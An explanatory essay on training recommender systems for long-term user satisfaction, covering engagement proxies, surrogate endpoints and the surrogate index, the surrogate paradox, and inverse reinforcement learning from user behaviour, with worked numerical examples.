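# Optimising for long-term user satisfaction through observable proxies

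## The problem: what users value is measured rarely and late

Recommender systems, such as those behind Facebook's news feed, the YouTube homepage and Netflix, are software that selects a few items for each person from a very large collection of videos, posts, news stories or films. The companies that run these systems want people to find the product worth having, but they train the software mostly on behaviour, such as what people click, how long they watch and whether they come back. Vendrov and Nixon argue in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that such measures are easy to collect but only weakly correlated with what users care about. Evidence on how weak the correlation is, and whether anything can strengthen it, is scarce for practical reasons.

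### From behaviour to ranking

When someone opens a short-video app, the system gathers candidate videos and a trained model predicts, for each one, how likely this person is to click it, like it, share it, comment on it or watch it to the end. Those predictions decide which videos appear. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *UniFormer*, describe this arrangement at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The core of the ranking formula is typically a weighted sum, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a summary of a workshop with seven large platforms:

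score = w₁ · p(click) + w₂ · p(like) + w₃ · p(share) + …

Here p(click) is the predicted probability of a click and w₁ is the weight the company gives it. The formula often has hundreds more terms. Companies want to know which weights keep users longest, but the workshop found no agreed method for estimating them.

Engineers can train a recommendation model without asking users anything. The log records what each person did after each video appeared, and engineers adjust the model until its predictions fit the log. Model designs change quickly, but the kind of data they use changes much less. Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023. When the platform, now called X, released new code in January 2026, the trade outlet PPC Land reported that X's engineers had removed every hand-built feature and now relied on a large neural network to estimate relevance from each user's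 history of likes, replies, shares and other interactions.

That history is enormous. Kuaishou's app has over 400 million daily users, who generate about 50 billion interactions a day across more than 100 million items, according to *PROMISE* (2026), a paper on another model trained on its logs. Direct answers are much rarer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026), also from Kuaishou, describes a one-tap question at the bottom of the screen, "Are you satisfied with this video?" Because questions interrupt people, the app shows it on only about 0.5% of video views, and viewers answer fewer than 2% of the time when they see it, so fewer than one view in 10,000 yields an answer. The question also appears only after the viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so videos that people swipe away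 at once rarely get an answer.

Even those answers concern a single video, seconds after the user watched it. Measuring satisfaction with the whole app after three months takes three months, whatever the budget, but most online experiments run for two weeks or less (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, *Evaluating for the Long Term*, 2026). Academic researchers are hardly better placed. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), written by a team that runs a news recommender for research, reports little or no published work that follows users' experience over time or examines how long a change takes to "take hold". The team's readers are unpaid volunteers, and it was considering paying them to complete surveys.

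A late answer is also hard to trace to its causes. Someone who watches 50 videos a day sees 4,500 in three months. The reply "somewhat satisfied" reflects all of them, along with other influences such as a new job, an exam period or changes to rival apps.

### Engagement, retention, satisfaction and wellbeing

Arguments about recommender systems often conflate four things. *Engagement* is observable use of a product, such as clicks, likes and watch time. *Retention* is whether users are still active, or still subscribed, after a set period. *Satisfaction* is a user's own judgement of the product or of an item in it, and measuring it usually requires a survey. *Wellbeing* is how well a person's life is going, judged by a validated questionnaire or some other stated standard. The four often rise together, but any two of them can diverge, and some of these cases are better documented than others.

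In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos for clicks alone and began ranking them for a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term, according to the company account that Cunningham and colleagues cite. One plausible reason is that misleading thumbnails attract clicks but disappoint viewers.

The best evidence on how engagement relates to satisfaction is an audit of Twitter by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Twitter's own experiments had already established that the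 engagement-based ranking makes people spend more time on the site. Yet participants rated its choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings), and its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twenty tweets at one sitting are a small sample of anyone's experience, and the audit did not ask whether people were satisfied with Twitter as a whole.

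Engagement can also fall substantially with little change in wellbeing. In 2020 experiments, a more chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking experiments, even large ones, typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing and political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The true effect may be zero, or it may be too small for the samples to detect.

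The evidence that satisfaction and wellbeing diverge is weaker. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The number of users who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people compared users of the new ranking with a *holdout*, a group kept on the old ranking for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing. But the satisfaction gain was so small that the survey could easily have missed a matching gain in wellbeing. A later internal document also described the effects on related satisfaction measures as non-significant or barely significant.

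An experiment with over 1,000 American college students found a wider gap between continued use and satisfaction. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues ran it with real money at stake and described it in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). The figures here come from their later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026). TikTok users wanted $55 on average to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. But they would have paid $24 on average to have TikTok switched off for all participating students on their campus, including themselves, and 60% of them put a negative value on the platform. The share of unhappy users depends on the method, since only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app when asked directly. The researchers interpret the dollar amounts as a measure of welfare. On that interpretation, the experiment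 also shows that retention can differ from wellbeing, though it measures wellbeing by willingness to pay and students are not typical of all users.

### A running example, and some terms

Suppose a video app has one million users and records their clicks and watch time every day. Each month, 2,000 users answer a satisfaction survey, and every three months the company sends out a wellbeing questionnaire. If everyone opens the app daily, three months produce 90 million user-days of behaviour and 6,000 satisfaction answers, or one answer for every 15,000 user-days.

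The team cares about satisfaction after three months. This is its *target outcome*, which is hard to measure and available only after a delay. In its place, the team uses watch time as a *proxy*, a measure that is easy to collect and frequently observed.

To find out whether a new ranking is better, the team can run an *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to two versions of the product. Since chance alone decides who gets which version, any difference between the groups that is too large for chance must come from the version. With surveys this scarce, though, chance covers a lot. If the team splits the whole app in half, each half supplies 1,000 answers a month. With about 70% of users satisfied, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the halves is

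1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.04,

or four percentage points. For a yes-or-no behaviour that the app logs for all 500,000 users in each half, and that is equally common, the same formula gives less than 0.2 points. Shrinking the satisfaction margin to half a point would take about 65,000 answers from each half, which is more than five years of surveys. Facebook's 2018 gain was no larger than that.

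Teams can look for patterns in the data they already have, but these may reflect *confounding*, where a common cause makes two measures move together though neither drives the other. Free time could be such a cause. Suppose half of an app's users have plenty of it, watch for 90 minutes a day, and 80% of them are satisfied. The other half are busy, watch for 30 minutes, and 60% of them are satisfied. An analyst who compares the groups finds that an extra hour of watching goes with a satisfaction rate 20 percentage points higher. The team then adds autoplay and everyone watches for an hour longer, but satisfaction doesn't change because users have no more free time than before.

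A *causal diagram*, which draws each quantity as a point and each direct effect as an arrow, shows the mistake. In this example, arrows run from free time to both watch time and satisfaction. No arrow runs from watch time to satisfaction, so raising watch time has no effect on satisfaction.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program, called an agent, takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. In the app, the action is choosing the next video, and the reward is whatever the team decides to count. If the team counts minutes watched, training favours any choice that adds minutes.

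### The forecasting problem

The team's difficulty has a compact formal statement. Let x stand for what the app knows when it makes a choice: the user, the candidate item, the time of day. Let s stand for the cheap signals that follow, such as a click, the seconds watched and a return visit the next day. Let y be the target outcome. The company holds

- N pairs (x, s), where N runs to many millions;
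- n triples (x, s, y), where n is a few thousand.

The first task is prediction. The team uses the triples to train a function f so that f(x, s) comes close to the average y among cases with that x and s. The pairs help as well, because they reveal in great detail which signals tend to follow which items. The second task is choice. At the moment of choosing, the signals do not exist yet, so the team averages f over the signals that each candidate is likely to produce,

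V(x) = E[ f(x, S) | x ],

and shows the item with the highest V. (E stands for the average, and the capital S for signals not yet observed.)

Li and colleagues formulate this problem for single videos, where each user has many recorded behaviours but few questionnaire answers. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans poses the same problem for judgements that take a person days of research, with quick guesses as the signal that is easy to collect. A three-month outcome is harder to handle than either, because y then describes a user's whole history with the app. Either x has to summarise thousands of videos, or the team has to compare entire ranking policies instead of individual videos.

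The function f can predict satisfaction well and still lead to a poor choice of ranking, because it describes how people behaved under the old ranking. In the autoplay example, f could forecast satisfaction from watch time quite accurately until the team acted on the forecast.

### What the two tools contribute

Causal models address that gap. A team can use them to work out whether changing the signal changes the outcome, and under what conditions an estimate from old data still holds for a new product. The video app's team would write down the causal links it believes in, then check, with experiments where possible, whether a change that increases watch time also increases satisfaction three months later. The team still needs some measurements of satisfaction, y, to check those links against.

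*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) takes observed behaviour and works out which reward function would explain it. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation and action a number. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, from a given reward to behaviour. A viewer who skips ten celebrity clips and then watches a twenty-minute repair tutorial to the end presumably puts some value on learning to repair things. IRL is attractive to a product team because it needs only the logs the team already has, not survey answers.

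Inferring a reward from users' behaviour requires an assumption about how people choose, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose one student opens TikTok every evening because she enjoys it, and another because she is afraid of being left out. Their logs would look much the same, so a model that assumes people choose what they like would assign both students the same values. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked people why they kept using a platform they wished did not exist, fear of missing out was the main reason for 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users. The inferred reward is also a new proxy, so the team still has to find out whether increasing it would leave people more satisfied.

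Evidence on the two tools comes from several kinds of work. Mathematical results and simulations show what follows if their assumptions hold. Offline tests hide known answers from a model and check whether it can recover them, so they test its predictions but not the choices made with them. Platform logs cover huge numbers of people over months, but they are subject to the confounding that the free-time example illustrates. Controlled experiments are the most reliable way to establish cause and effect, but the long-run outcome they measure is usually continued use. Surveys collect people's views directly, but only from those who reply. Deployed systems show what happens when a proxy is fully optimised, but the company chooses which results to publish. For instance, Chen and colleagues report that their new model raised watch time by 0.7% on Kuaishou's main app and by 1.1% on its lighter version,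 which is good evidence that people watched more but not necessarily that they were more satisfied.

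## Theory: when a short-term measure can stand in for a long-term outcome

Medical researchers faced slow and costly outcomes long before internet companies did. A cancer trial that waits for deaths can take many years, so researchers often measure something earlier, such as whether tumours have shrunk. They call a short-term outcome a *surrogate endpoint*, or *surrogate*, when they use it to estimate a treatment's effect on a long-term one. In the 1980s, some definitions required little more than a good correlation with the long-term outcome. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a stricter criterion, which researchers who evaluate product changes at Netflix and WeChat still build on.

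### Prentice's criterion

Prentice started from what a trial has to deliver. If two drugs do equally well on the surrogate, doctors want to conclude that they do equally well on survival. If the drugs differ on the surrogate, doctors want to conclude that they differ on survival too. Write W for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. Leaving aside the timing of events, which Prentice's version tracks, a surrogate has to satisfy

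P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S) and P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).

The equality means that among patients with the same surrogate result, survival doesn't depend on which drug they took. The inequality means that the surrogate carries some information about survival.

The equality is hard to satisfy. Tumour shrinkage violates it if one of the drugs has life-threatening side effects, because some deaths are then unrelated to the tumour. It also fails if one drug often shrinks tumours partway and the trial counts only complete disappearance. A good surrogate can also be hard to define. In Prentice's example, researchers studying breast cancer screening want to use diagnoses of "advanced" cancer in place of deaths. Their definition has to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis run almost no risk of dying from the disease, but broadening it makes it harder to meet the other requirement, that screened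 and unscreened women run the same risk after the diagnosis.

Whether a measure meets the criterion also depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to work in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice concluded that looking for a universal surrogate was impractical. Similarly, the video app's first-week sessions might be a good surrogate for satisfaction when the team improves its recommendations, but a poor one when it sends more notifications.

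Relying on a short-term measure only because it correlates with a long-term outcome can be dangerous. Patients with irregular heartbeats (arrhythmias) were more likely to die of heart problems, so a drug that reduced arrhythmias was approved. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that follow-up trials found the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

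### The causal diagram

In the ideal case, the causal diagram is a chain:

treatment → surrogate → outcome.

Everything the treatment does to the outcome passes through the surrogate, and Prentice's equality holds. Two additions to the diagram break it.

A surrogate can fail when the treatment also affects the outcome directly, as a cancer drug can through its side effects. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains how a surrogate in cancer trials can predict survival even though improving the surrogate brings no benefit. If a drug's lethal toxicity grows in proportion to its effect on the tumour, the harm can cancel the gain.

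The other is a hidden common cause of the surrogate and the outcome. This is easier to miss because, as *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) points out, the equality can fail even when the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. In the autoplay example from the previous section, people with free time watch for 90 minutes a day and busy people for 30. Suppose the team switches on autoplay for a random half of all users, and everyone in that half watches for an extra hour. Among users who watch for 90 minutes, those without autoplay are people with free time, and 80% are satisfied, while those with autoplay are busy people, and 60% are satisfied. The version of the app therefore predicts satisfaction among users with identical watch time, although autoplay hasn't changed anyone's satisfaction.

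Watch time in this example is a *collider*, a variable with two causes. Comparing people with the same value of a collider creates an association between its causes, here autoplay and free time. In *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, a paper from Netflix and Cornell, Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) call the problem "exceedingly commonplace". They note that on a subscription streaming service, free time increases both how much people watch and how likely they are to stay subscribed, so estimates that ignore it exaggerate the long-term effects of product changes.

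### The surrogate index

A single measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines several short-term outcomes into one number, the *surrogate index*. This is each person's predicted long-term outcome, based on their short-term outcomes and what was known about them before the treatment.

The method needs two data sets. An experiment records each user's treatment W, short-term outcomes S and prior characteristics X, but ends too early to record Y. A historical sample records S, X and Y, but not the treatment. The calculation has three steps:

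1. In the historical sample, fit a function that gives the average long-term outcome for each combination of short-term outcomes and characteristics: h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
2. Apply h to every user in the experiment.
3. Average the results in each arm and subtract: effect = average h in the treatment group − average h in the control group.

The function h does the same job as f in the forecasting problem above, but it predicts a user's outcome after three months rather than the value of a single video. If h is linear, the method becomes a weighted sum. In an education example that the researchers give, a policymaker wants to know how smaller classes affect high school graduation but has only reading and mathematics scores. The estimate is then

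effect on graduation = b₁ × (effect on reading) + b₂ × (effect on mathematics),

where the weights b₁ and b₂ come from a regression of graduation on the two scores in older data. Without such a regression, the policymaker would have to decide by judgement how much each score matters.

For the video app, suppose the only surrogate is whether a user had at least three sessions in the first week. The logs and later surveys show that 70% of these frequent users are satisfied after three months, against 30% of the rest. In an experiment, a change to the app raises the share of frequent users from 40% to 45%. The index gives

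- old version: 0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 30% = 46%
- new version: 0.45 × 70% + 0.55 × 30% = 48%

and the team expects satisfaction to rise by two percentage points, without waiting three months.

Using more surrogates can make the estimate more robust. Athey and colleagues consider a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. If its old advertisements were informative, the people who clicked were usually interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases well. A new clickbait advertisement also attracts clicks from people with no interest in buying. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second surrogate helps, because those people leave quickly.

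Even poor measures help if there are enough of them, under certain conditions. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, treat the true surrogate as something nobody observes, such as a user's current satisfaction, and treat clicks and session lengths as noisy measurements of it. In their simplest case, k measurements with independent noise recover only a fraction of the true effect,

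k·σ_S² / (k·σ_S² + σ_E²),

where σ_S² is the variance of the unobserved surrogate and σ_E² is the variance of the noise. If the noise variance is four times as large, one measurement recovers 20% of the effect, ten recover 71% and a hundred recover 96%. The result depends on the noise being independent. If all hundred measurements also rise with free time, the errors no longer average out, and the index partly measures free time.

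### Three assumptions

The index equals the true long-term effect if three assumptions hold.

*Unconfounded treatment* means that, among users with the same characteristics X, nothing that affects the outcomes also affects who gets the treatment. Random assignment guarantees this. If users choose whether to switch on a new feature, the most enthusiastic users will probably do so first, and the team will mistake their enthusiasm for an effect of the feature.

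*Full mediation* means that, among users with the same S and X, the treatment is independent of Y. This is Prentice's equality applied to all the surrogates together, and Athey and colleagues call it surrogacy. Direct paths from the treatment to Y and hidden common causes both violate it.

*Comparability* means that users with the same S and X have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in the historical sample and in the experiment. Earlier work on surrogates relied on this assumption without stating it. It can fail if the historical sample comes from another country or an earlier version of the app. Every combination of S and X in the experiment also has to occur in the historical sample. If the new version produces users with 40 sessions a week and the old logs contain none, h can only extrapolate. When Y is satisfaction, the historical sample includes only people who answered a survey,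 so the team has to assume that people who ignore surveys are as satisfied as respondents who behave the same way.

A team can break these assumptions by acting on them, as in an example from the industry workshop that Sigerson and colleagues summarise. Past experiments might show that changes that raise engagement on day 7 also raise it on day 60. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, engagement on day 7 will rise, but the old relationship with day 60 may no longer hold.

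A team can't detect such a failure from the data used to build the index. Athey and colleagues prove that the three core conditions together have no testable implications in the two samples, since neither sample records both the treatment and the long-term outcome. To check them, a team needs at least one experiment that runs long enough to measure Y. If full mediation or comparability fails but the treatment is randomly assigned, the method still correctly estimates the treatment's effect on the index, which is a weighted mix of short-term behaviour, but this may differ from the effect on satisfaction.

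### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. Officials had assigned people to it at random, and researchers had followed them for nine years, so the long-term effect was already known. In Riverside, where 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were in the control group, GAIN raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

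The researchers then treated Riverside's long-term outcomes as unknown. For the historical sample, they used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had received the programme there. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters after assignment.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
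| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

*Estimated effect on nine-year employment in Riverside, in percentage points. The true figure from the experiment is 6.4.*

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true effect, seven and a half years early. Assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points, almost twice the true figure, because the effect faded. For earnings, the index gave an estimate of $239 a quarter after six quarters, against a true figure of $249. Its estimates were also more precise than the experiment's, with standard errors 35% smaller for employment. The extra precision comes from replacing each person's actual outcome with a prediction, which removes variation that the surrogates can't explain. If full mediation fails, some of that variation is part of the treatment's effect, so the precision is misleading.

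Because the long-term outcomes were available, the researchers could also test the assumptions. Full mediation clearly failed with one quarter of surrogates, as employment over the nine years was 5.2 points higher for people in the programme than for people in the control group with the same surrogates. With six quarters, the gap was a statistically insignificant 0.4 points. Comparability failed even with six quarters. Employment was 1.1 points lower for Riverside residents than for people elsewhere with the same history, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The estimate was probably still accurate because a uniform gap lowers both arms equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, whereas a gap that varied with the surrogates would not cancel.

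This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Without assuming full mediation, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Without assuming comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4 points. Both ranges include zero, so the data alone don't show whether the programme helped or hurt.

The test was also easier than the video app's problem. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, and the gains in those quarters account for about two of the 6.4 points. The surrogates included early measurements of the outcome itself, whereas a team that cares about satisfaction may have only clicks and watch time. And nobody could have known after six quarters that six would be enough. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results, so that later studies of similar programmes can reuse them.

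### The surrogate paradox

In the video app example, the team expected a gain of two points. Suppose the change was a nagging notification that brings people back. The share of frequent users still rises to 45%, but only 60% of them are now satisfied.

| | Share of frequent users | Satisfied, frequent users | Satisfied, other users | Satisfied, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40% | 70% | 30% | 46% |
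| New version, according to the index | 45% | 70% | 30% | 48% |
| New version, in fact | 45% | 60% | 30% | 43.5% |

The notification raises the surrogate, and frequent users are more satisfied than others, yet the notification lowers overall satisfaction by 2.5 points. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, and showed that it can occur even when a surrogate meets several of the formal criteria that statisticians had proposed. The heart drug is a medical example of the paradox.

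Full mediation fails here because satisfaction among frequent users depends on whether they received the notification. Comparability also fails because the logs contain no users who received it.

Part of the fall from 70% to 60% could come from a change in who the frequent users are. Suppose the notification annoys nobody, but the extra 5% of users it brings back are no happier than before, so 30% of them are satisfied. The satisfaction rate among frequent users then falls to

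(40 × 70% + 5 × 30%) / 45 ≈ 65.6%,

and overall satisfaction stays at exactly 46%. The change in composition alone wipes out the predicted gain. The rest of the fall, from 65.6% to 60%, means that the notification made some people less satisfied. A fall of less than five points in the satisfaction of frequent users is enough to turn a promising result into a worthless one, and session counts would not reveal it.

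VanderWeele proved in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (2013) that the surrogate paradox requires at least one of three things: a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome that opposes its effect through the surrogate, a common cause of the surrogate and the outcome, or a mismatch between the people whose surrogate the treatment raises and the people whose outcome depends on the surrogate.

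The mismatch is the least obvious, and Bibaut and colleagues describe a version of it for streaming services. Suppose 80% of subscribers are loyal, and 99% of them will renew however much they watch. The other 20% are wavering. A new homepage leads loyal subscribers to watch one more session a week and wavering subscribers to watch half a session less, and this drop in viewing cuts the wavering group's renewal rate from 60% to 50%. Average use rises by 0.7 sessions a week, but the overall renewal rate falls by two percentage points. This happens even though more viewing never makes anyone less likely to renew and the homepage affects renewals only through viewing. A positive causal effect of the surrogate on the outcome therefore doesn't rule out the paradox, a point that *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) also emphasises.

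If the team can tell loyal subscribers from wavering ones in advance, it can include that distinction in X. The index then gives heavy weight to the waverers' lost sessions and very little to the loyal subscribers' extra ones. But the outcome is still renewal, so the index would count people who stayed out of fear of missing out as successes.

### Why permanent changes violate full mediation

GAIN was a temporary treatment that affected participants' later employment through the jobs and skills they had gained. A new ranking algorithm usually stays in place. Three months after launch, it still chooses what people see, so it affects their satisfaction in ways that their behaviour in the first week can't fully capture. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a permanent change violates the classical assumption by definition.

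In *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023) show that the index in this situation estimates the effect of a treatment that stops when the team measures the surrogates.

An index based on the first week can greatly underestimate a long-term gain. Suppose users are either content or fed up with the app. Each week, 10% of content users become fed up and 10% of fed-up users become content again, so half of all users are content at any time. A new ranking reduces the weekly loss of content users from 10% to 8%. After one week, 51% are content, a gain of one point. After 13 weeks the gain has grown to 5.1 points, because the new ranking prevents some losses every week. The index takes the one-point gain from the first week and applies the old ranking's rates to the remaining 12 weeks. Under those rates, any gap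 between two groups shrinks by a fifth each week, so the predicted gain at week 13 is less than 0.1 points.

Tran and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated streaming service, with subscription revenue as the outcome. The longer the treatment lasted, the more the index underestimated its effect. An underestimate can still lead to the right decision. In 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But a team weighing a long-term gain against a downside needs to know how large the gain is.

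### Weaker assumptions

Several methods replace full mediation with something less demanding.

**Markov structure.** Tran and colleagues assume the *Markov property*, under which what happens to a user next depends only on the user's current state and current treatment. The team can then run a short experiment to measure how users move between states under the new version, and apply those rates repeatedly. In the example above, the team learns from one week of data that the new ranking loses 8% of content users a week, and repeating this for 13 weeks gives the correct gain of 5.1 points. The treatment can keep affecting users directly, and the team needs no historical sample.

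The method assumes that the rates stay the same, apart from shifts that affect both groups equally. If the new ranking's advantage is a novelty that disappears after three weeks, the true gain after 13 weeks is 0.3 points, not the forecast 5.1. The method also requires data on the relevant state. When Tran and colleagues added a hidden state to their simulation, the estimates became severely biased as its influence grew. This is a serious obstacle for forecasting satisfaction, because a user who is slowly getting bored may look the same in the logs as one who isn't.

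Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, similarly assume that past treatment affects later outcomes only through users' intermediate behaviour, while current treatment may also affect them directly. They tested their method on two WeChat experiments with over a million users each, using the early periods to forecast the later ones. Its bias was on average 59.8% lower than that of two simpler forecasts, one of which assumed that the early effect would stay constant. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the paper's running example of a long-term outcome is click-through rate, which measures engagement rather than satisfaction.

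**Linear structural models.** These deal with hidden common causes. Suppose satisfaction depends on sessions S and free time U according to

Y = β·S + θ·U + noise.

The logs can't separate β, the effect of an extra session, from the influence of free time. Randomised experiments can, because a random assignment is unrelated to anyone's free time. If an experiment changes Y only through sessions, then

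β = (effect on Y) / (effect on S).

The experiment is an *instrument*, meaning that it shifts S but has no other connection to Y. In the autoplay example, viewing rose by an hour and satisfaction didn't change, so β is zero, whereas the estimate from the logs was 20 points per hour. Bibaut and colleagues extend this approach to curved relationships and to collections of many past experiments, each with a small effect. Free time and sessions must still contribute separately to the outcome, because no single β can describe both groups if an extra session pleases people with free time and irritates busy people.

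The approach can tolerate some direct effects, meaning effects on satisfaction that bypass the surrogate. If, across past experiments, these are unrelated to how much each change moves the surrogate, they add noise to the estimate of β but don't bias it. Geneticists who use genes as instruments call this condition the InSIDE assumption. It lets a team estimate the part of a new change's effect that passes through the surrogate, but not the rest. Notifications could easily violate it, since those that bring back the most people may also be the most annoying.

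**Proxies for unobserved confounders.** A team that can't measure free time may have rough indicators of it, such as the share of viewing on weekday afternoons and a survey answer about working hours. Adjusting for one indicator removes only part of the confounding, because the indicator is noisy. The team can remove more by using both. In the linear case, it predicts one indicator from the other and the surrogate, then adjusts for the prediction, which no longer contains the predicted indicator's noise. This works if the two indicators' errors are unrelated and neither has its own connection to satisfaction. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops an approach of this kind for the surrogate index. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022) uses the order of the short-term outcomes, so that behaviour at different times can help correct for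 a confounder that persists throughout. Bibaut and colleagues also use some short-term outcomes as proxies to adjust for effects that bypass the main surrogates.

All these methods depend on what the team records, and *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (2026) treats this as a choice to make before the experiment starts. Historical data often include the long-term outcome but are confounded, while a short experiment avoids the confounding but ends before that outcome can be observed. The paper works out which short-term measurements let each source make up for the other's weakness. The video app's team could use a two-week experiment to ask some users how much free time they have and whether the notifications annoy them, neither of which appears in its logs.

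## Theory: inferring what users value from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs only the logs, whereas most of the methods in the previous section also need a sample in which the team has measured satisfaction. Like revealed preference in economics, IRL infers what people want from what they choose, but it handles sequences of choices in which each choice affects the next.

### The user as the agent

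When engineers train a recommender by reinforcement learning, the recommender is the agent and the user is part of its environment. IRL swaps the roles. The user is the agent, the app is the environment, and the model has five parts:

- A *state* s is the user's current situation, such as the video on the screen and the time of day.
- An *action* a is something the user can do there, such as watch, skip or close the app.
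- The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state s′ after an action. They depend heavily on the recommender, because it picks the next video.
- The *reward* r(s, a) is what the action is worth to the user at that moment. Nobody observes it.
- The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives to the next step relative to the present one.

The logs record how often users take each action in each state. These frequencies are the users' *policy*, written π(a | s), and the task is to find a reward function that would produce it.

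Li and de Rijke (2017), in *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, tried to infer what visitors to an archaeological museum valued from their use of interactive displays on eight topics. A state combined the topic, the object's place in the display and the time spent on it, and an action was the choice of the next topic. The reward was a weighted sum of these features, with separate weights for 1,135 sessions by children and 3,559 by adults. Food had the highest weight in both groups. Architecture had a weight of −0.71 for adults and +0.27 for children. Li and de Rijke compared the two groups but did not check the results against what visitors said they had enjoyed, so the experiment is evidence about what visitors chose rather than how satisfied they were.

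### From choices to rewards

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the IRL problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function for training an artificial agent. They also argued that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does. In the video app, a record of which clips someone watched is little help when the catalogue changes, but a description such as "values learning to repair things" also applies to new clips.

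The first methods assumed that people choose perfectly. But a reward of zero everywhere then fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Early algorithms therefore looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour scored higher than the alternatives by the widest margin. Real users are inconsistent, though. Someone who picks the tutorial today may pick the celebrity clip tomorrow, so there is often no consistent choice for a reward to explain.

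Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for this inconsistency. It assumes that the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and then carrying on as usual, and the sum runs over all the available actions. Each extra unit of value multiplies the odds of a choice by about 2.7. (Entropy is a measure of randomness. Among the policies that fit the observed averages, the method picks the most random one, so it builds in as little else as possible.)

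The value of being in a state is V(s) = ln Σ_b exp Q(s, b). The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

Researchers usually fit the reward by maximum likelihood. They write r as a weighted sum of features, start with a guess at the weights, compute the policy those weights imply, and adjust the weights until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If users watch more repair videos than the current weights predict, the weight on repair videos goes up. The fitting stops when the predicted and observed feature averages agree.

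Suppose users open a clickbait clip on 58.4% of visits to an app's homepage, open a serious article on 21.6%, and leave on the other 20%. After the clip, 10% leave, and after the article, 50% leave. If leaving is always worth zero, the choice rule gives V(s) = −ln π(leave | s), which is about 1.61 on the homepage, 2.30 after the clip and 0.69 after the article. The values of the other choices follow from these numbers and the choice probabilities.

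| | Clickbait clip | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Value of choosing it, Q | ln(58.4/20) = 1.07 | ln(21.6/20) = 0.08 |
| Value of the state it leads to, V | −ln 0.10 = 2.30 | −ln 0.50 = 0.69 |
| Reward if γ = 0.9 | −1.00 | −0.55 |
| Reward if γ = 0.5 | −0.08 | −0.27 |

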